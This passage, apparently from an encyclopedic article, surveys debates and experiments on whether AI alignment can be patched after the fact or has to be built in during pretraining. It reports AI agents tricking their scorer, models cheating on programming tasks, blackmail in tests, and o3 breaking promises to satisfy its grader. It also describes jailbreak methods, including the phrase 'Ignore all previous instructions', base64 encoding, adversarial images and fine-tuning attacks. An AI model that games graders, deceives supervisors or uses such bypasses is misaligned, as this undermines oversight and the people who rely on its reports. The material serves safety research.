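| Independently trained systems | Chance that all are aligned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

To be 99% sure that all 100 systems are aligned, developers would need a method that works 99.99% of the time. The table exaggerates the danger if one misaligned system among many aligned ones does little harm. Each system in the table is a separate training run rather than a copy, because a million copies of one model share the same values and will mostly be aligned or misaligned together.

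By the same arithmetic, an attacker who tries 100 independent attacks against a defence that stops 99% of them has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. However, the attacker can then use the successful attack against every user of that defence, which is the difference Pope had in mind.

He also thought developers could turn a 99% method into a nearly perfect one, for example by training several models and having them check one another. If three models fail independently and decide by majority vote, the chance that at least two are misaligned is about 0.03%. But the same assumption of independence failed for the seven hidden keys. If all three models learn the same fault from the same data, the risk stays near 1%.

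Pope acknowledged that users attack AI systems, and that ChatGPT resisted ordinary misuse well but failed quickly against a clever prompter. He denied that this made it misaligned. He argued that any human, however moral, would act badly under enough pain or exhaustion, and that what matters is whether someone seeks out or avoids such conditions. By his account, ChatGPT did not try to jailbreak itself and, when asked, preferred not to be jailbroken. He added that anyone who applied security mindset to a child's values would be a terrible parent.

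Pope also argues that alignment lacks the clear results that make attacks so instructive in security. Everyone agrees that a system has failed when a tiger team prints its password list, but researchers disagreed for years about "optimization demons", hypothetical patterns that exploit flaws in a training process to keep themselves going. One person built an artificial case with 16 dimensions in which gradient descent produced a demon. About two and a half years later, someone else raised the number of dimensions to 1,000, still far fewer than in a real network, and got very different results. This weakly suggested that larger networks are safer, but people still disagreed about what it meant.

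The obvious reply to Pope is that the trained AI may become the adversary he said was missing. He accepted that a sufficiently bad failure would create one, and that security mindset would then be appropriate. But a misaligned AI that doesn't exist yet can't interfere with the work of preventing it. A commenter answered that developers still choose the training objective and data, and that they need security mindset to do so if most choices lead to a misaligned AI. Pope thought many more choices would work, because large pretrained models already generalize sensibly from limited instructions. He also doubted that gradient descent would produce a hidden agent that manipulates its own training.

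*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports, after an inquiry by the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, that OpenAI agents spent days jointly trying to trick the program that scored them. Trained systems can therefore supply adversarial pressure themselves, although one incident is not enough to establish how often training produces such systems.

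### Detecting misalignment and trying again

*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay by an Anthropic researcher, proposes making repeated correction the main plan for early AGI, meaning systems about as capable as human experts. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Under this plan, developers take a pretrained model, train it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and audit it at several points with many different methods. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the post-training as far as necessary, and try again. After release, they keep monitoring the model and repeat the process if they find new warning signs.

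The plan depends on finding a seriously misaligned model before it does irreparable harm. No single test would be reliable enough, but the essay predicts that half a dozen good ones could catch any dangerous model of this capability. The tests might include attempts to provoke bad behaviour and studies of the model's internal workings. Anthropic had already used the loop on a small scale, when tests of partly trained versions of its model Claude 3.7 showed it cheating on programming tasks. Changes to the training reduced but did not eliminate the cheating.

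The plan seems to follow some of Coral's own advice, since its tests are supposed to be largely independent and it states in advance what will trigger a change. But every round selects for models that pass the tests, whether or not they are aligned. Suppose the tests pass every aligned model and miss 1% of misaligned ones. If half of all training attempts go wrong, developers will need about two attempts, and a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being misaligned. If 99% of attempts go wrong, they will need about 50, and the model that finally passes is about as likely to be misaligned as aligned. A long series of failures is therefore a reason to suspect the model that finally passes. The essay suggests that developers with a full set of excellent tests might safely repeat the loop thousands of times, but that with only two or three tests, even a handful of rounds could end badly.

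Pace had described another way for tests to fail. If prison guards start watching one office block, the prisoners may dig their tunnel under the next one instead. To look for such gaps, the bumpers plan has a red team build misaligned models and try to get them past every test. If the team fails, that is only indirect evidence of safety. The plan may also stop working once AI systems are substantially better than humans at reasoning. Anthropic hopes that earlier, aligned systems will have helped to find something better by then.

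The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025), also ranked detection above prevention, but he was mainly concerned with people who misuse AI. An attacker needs only one answer to defeat a model's refusals, but must go unnoticed on every query to avoid detection. If a monitor catches 5% of harmful queries and its misses are independent, someone who sends 100 of them has a 0.6% chance of escaping notice. Detection also helps when most people who ask a question have good reasons, because an investigator can look into a suspicious case without the model refusing everyone.

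Barak still wanted developers to build safety in at every stage, including training and monitoring, so that they could use later discoveries. He pointed out that finding a software vulnerability is of little use if nobody has already built a secure way to send out patches. Even then, adoption can be slow. Researchers knew of weaknesses in the hash function MD5 in 1996, and many systems still used it in 2020. On his account, patching is essential, and developers have to design in the ability to do it.

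### Analogies and the record of patching

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) objected to this whole style of argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They complained that the book relies on parables and analogies where it should offer evidence. Its chapter on why AI systems would be misaligned devotes more than 1,400 words to an imaginary company and roughly 800 to a conversation between two aliens, but cites almost no experiments. The same complaint applies to the story of Mr. Topaz. The reviewers have a stake in the answer. They run an AI company, Mechanize, and begin the review by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world.

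The book's online appendix lists real incidents, such as models that blackmailed people in tests or cheated on programming tasks. Barnett and colleagues replied that such behaviour is rare and typically human, which counts against the book's theory that AI systems have alien motives. That objection matters less for the adage, since a system that cheats the way a person would is still searching for loopholes. They also saw no reason to expect that superintelligent AI would face inputs chosen by an adversary. Barak expected that AI agents would face such inputs, since they take in material from many parties with conflicting interests.

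Their strongest evidence is the record of language models. They argued that OpenAI's models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 without any key discovery about alignment, because the company released them, observed problems and fixed those problems. Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer in the book, where they distinguish the period before an AI can kill everyone or resist changes to its goals from the period after. Developers can test their ideas only in the first period, but the ideas have to work in the second, on the first try. Every model from GPT-1 to GPT-5 belongs to the first period, so the models' good behaviour cannot settle whether the same approach will work in the second.

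Barnett and colleagues doubted that the line is so sharp. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world. They expected AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, in which people could still notice and correct problems. This is also an analogy, and it doesn't show how long AI would stay in that range. A long middle period would give developers many warnings, but they would also have to fix the causes, which the web developers in elspood's account failed to do year after year.

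## Early and late alignment training in language models

The adage took on a more specific meaning once developers began to pretrain language models and then align them. When post-training starts, a model has already learned from internet text that contains lies, insults and private details, and can imitate all of them. Whether post-training counts as bolting alignment on depends on what it changes in the model and how easily that change can be reversed.

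### Is post-training a retrofit?

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Post-training adjusts the same weights, and no request can bypass them. An external filter only checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks whatever looks harmful, so it resembles the password check that could be bypassed through an unguarded printing service. By this reasoning, post-training is closer to the selective rebuilding that Anderson's panel wanted to investigate than to add-on security.

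In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) call safety fine-tuning a retrofit. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can cover only a fraction of the texts that a model accepts. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply with the same request in another language or in base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The paper compares safety fine-tuning with securing the protocol that internet networks use to exchange routes for data. That protocol was developed without security in mind, so a dishonest operator can announce false routes and divert other people's traffic. Replacing it would be very expensive, so engineers have to build secure layers on top.

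Their most striking example is less clearly about timing. From September 2022 to July 2024, users could override a developer's instructions to OpenAI's models by typing "Ignore all previous instructions". Williams-King and colleagues explain that the model receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as one string, with no strict boundary between them. Earlier alignment training would not obviously help, since the model would still receive a single string. OpenAI eventually introduced a defence that ranks instructions by source, but other attacks still exploit the lack of a strict boundary.

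There is also evidence that post-training can update all of a model's weights and still leave its underlying abilities mostly intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over these abilities, and that a little more training revives them.

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, go furthest in calling for an early start. They describe current alignment as "lipstick on a pig". They point out that developers worked on ability first because early models were so weak, and added alignment once the models had become powerful, so nobody chose this order on its merits. They want to rewrite the pretraining text so that it conveys values "from training token 1 onward" (a token is a word or part of a word). The text would recount the experiences of a single "I" who reads books,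 talks with teachers and relatives, and moves from simple moral lessons to hard dilemmas. They hope this would make a model's knowledge and values difficult to separate.

Aydin and colleagues compare present-day AI with the first nuclear reactors, whose designers relied on external safety devices to control an unsafe core. After Chernobyl, engineers put much more work into reactors that are safe by design. But the proposal comes with no experiments, and its most practical step, rewriting the training text, depends on the kind of model they criticise. Existing post-trained models would do the rewriting, because people could not do it at the necessary scale. Aydin and colleagues argue that these models behave well as long as nobody is attacking them. If so, late alignment already works in friendly conditions, and the new model would get its values from models that were aligned late.

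Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, drew on his field's experience to warn alignment researchers in his 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. About ten years earlier, researchers had found that an imperceptible change to a photograph of a cat could make an image classifier label it "guacamole" with 99% confidence. Attackers find such changes with gradient descent, the same method used to train the network, but they adjust the image instead of the weights and try to increase the error.

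Many proposed defences failed. One, published at a leading security conference, protected a classifier that correctly labelled 92% of ordinary images. When Carlini ran its designers' own test attack, accuracy rose to about 100%, though an attack should lower it. He changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. By his count, researchers had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress.

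Carlini conceded that his field may have made its problem too hard by letting attackers inspect the whole model and alter any pixel, and he thought text might be easier to defend than images. But he could test an image defence in two days, and he doubted that anyone knew how to test one for a language model, because nobody can write a formula that identifies every answer explaining how to build a bomb. His account supports the claim that patching does not converge on a secure system. It offers less support for starting early, because researchers had tried to train resistance into the classifiers themselves and had still failed.

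### Experiments on early training

Korbak, Shi and colleagues compared early and late training directly in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), using models with 124 million weights, tiny by current standards. An automatic scorer rated every sentence of the pretraining text, for example for offensive language, and a marker in front of each sentence labelled it good or bad. To generate text, the researchers gave the model the "good" marker and let it continue. The model could thus learn from bad text without imitating it later. Its average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining.

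The late versions began as ordinary models, half or nine-tenths of the way through the training text, and used the markers only for the rest. On a measure of how much personal data the models leaked, the model trained with markers throughout scored 0.0013, while the late versions scored 0.0018 and 0.0023. An automated search for harmful prompts needed ten rounds to make the early model leak as much as the late one did after a single round. The scores were still climbing when the search ended, so the early model was not secure. The late models had also seen fewer markers in total, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of starting early from the effect of more feedback. It also did not test whether the advantage would survive further training.

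Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did test that, with models of 1.7 billion weights. They used other language models to rewrite harmful web pages so that the text explained the harm. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and into short moral lessons. After the same safety post-training, models with and without this preparation looked about equally safe. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests:

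| Pretraining text | Compliance after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons added | 20.0% |

Early training therefore worked better than late training here, and most of its benefit lasted. Simply leaving out harmful text made the results worse, perhaps because the model never learned to recognise a harmful request.

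The lowest compliance rate, 8.4%, also required a warning marker scattered through harmful passages. While the model writes, a search procedure considers several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. When Maini and colleagues introduced the marker only in fine-tuning, compliance after the mathematics training was about 30%. This is good evidence that the association must form during pretraining, but the search procedure operates after training, so the 8.4% result comes from combining pretraining with a later safeguard.

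Safety material can work better when it is introduced after pretraining has begun than when it is included from the start. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same kinds of material and model but varied the starting point. Some models received the safety material from the first token, while others were trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining before receiving it. In ordinary text generation, the models that started later were safer than those that started immediately. After mathematics training, starting at 20% worked best.

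Introducing safety material from the start of training usually worked best when the search procedure was running, but even then, models that started later held up better against automatically generated jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These models had seen less safety material overall, so quantity cannot explain their advantage. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can absorb safety lessons properly, but they did not test this explanation. Their results count against insisting on teaching values from the first token.

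These three experiments mostly concern offensive text and harmful requests. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied something closer to Yudkowsky's worry. They suspected that models learn how an AI behaves from what people write about AI, much of which describes machines that deceive or seize power. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights and asked them to choose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designing AI's own goals.

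A model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most of the text about AI reduced this to 31%. Adding invented documents about AI systems that behave well, which made up about 1% of the text, reduced it to 9%. The rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on questions for which the researchers had written no documents. After identical post-training, and with a prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rates were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the one pretrained with the extra documents.

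Tice and colleagues also tried adding the invented documents late. They took a model that had finished its 550 billion tokens of ordinary training and trained it on one billion more, half of them from these documents. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on about ten times as many such documents, spread throughout its training. Retrofitting a finished base model therefore worked almost as well as building the material in.

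The comparison with post-training was not quite fair, because the post-training examples dealt mainly with misuse and toxic language, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task. The effect persisted after the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless material, but it did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model behave badly in many other situations.

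### Removing dangerous knowledge

Leaving text out of pretraining works better when the aim is to keep a model from learning a subject. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models of the same size after removing documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the total. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on biological papers of the kind removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards used for comparison. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid the strongest of those safeguards, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

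The early method had a weakness that a late one could fix. The filtered models could answer correctly when a prompt contained a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. No combination of the two methods withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledged that 10,000 steps is not much training for a determined attacker, although good data for such an attack may be expensive to collect.

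They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. That would explain why training only on the safest text made Maini's models less safe.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used the method on a much larger system. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model was still far better at hacking, perhaps because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which nobody wants to remove. The example concerns only the model's abilities, so it provides no evidence about what the model would choose to do.

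### Reinforcement learning and deployed models

None of these experiments included the large-scale reinforcement learning that leading AI companies now use after pretraining. In this training, an automated grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and the model learns to score well. The model may learn to do the task as its developers intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader will score highly. Its behaviour is the same in either case whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

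*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

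The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of what the model had learned about the grader therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On average, this effect also grew in tests with trivial choices of programming style, though the strength of the trend varied between tests.

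The experiment shows that later training can greatly strengthen a tendency that was weak at the start, so a model that begins well may not stay that way. It does not show reinforcement learning destroying existing good values, because these versions had no safety training. The result also counts against the idea that late training has only superficial effects. If reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's focus on its grader, late training of some kind might also instil better aims.

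Højmark and colleagues argue that this fault could be hard to correct because a model that correctly guesses what its grader rewards scores as highly as an aligned model, which leaves training nothing to penalise. If developers punish a specific lapse, the model may simply learn what the grader rewards in that situation. The result could resemble Schell's treadmill, and it would also make the tests in the bumpers plan less reliable.

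Some late corrections help. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The company added instructions to Codex, its programming agent, which substantially reduced the omissions. This fix came even later than post-training and did not change the weights. But it applies only within Codex, and it addressed a fault that OpenAI had already found and could describe in words.

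It is harder to establish how much alignment training contributes to the safety of deployed models. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is little evidence that late alignment works, because these models would probably not have caused one even if it didn't.
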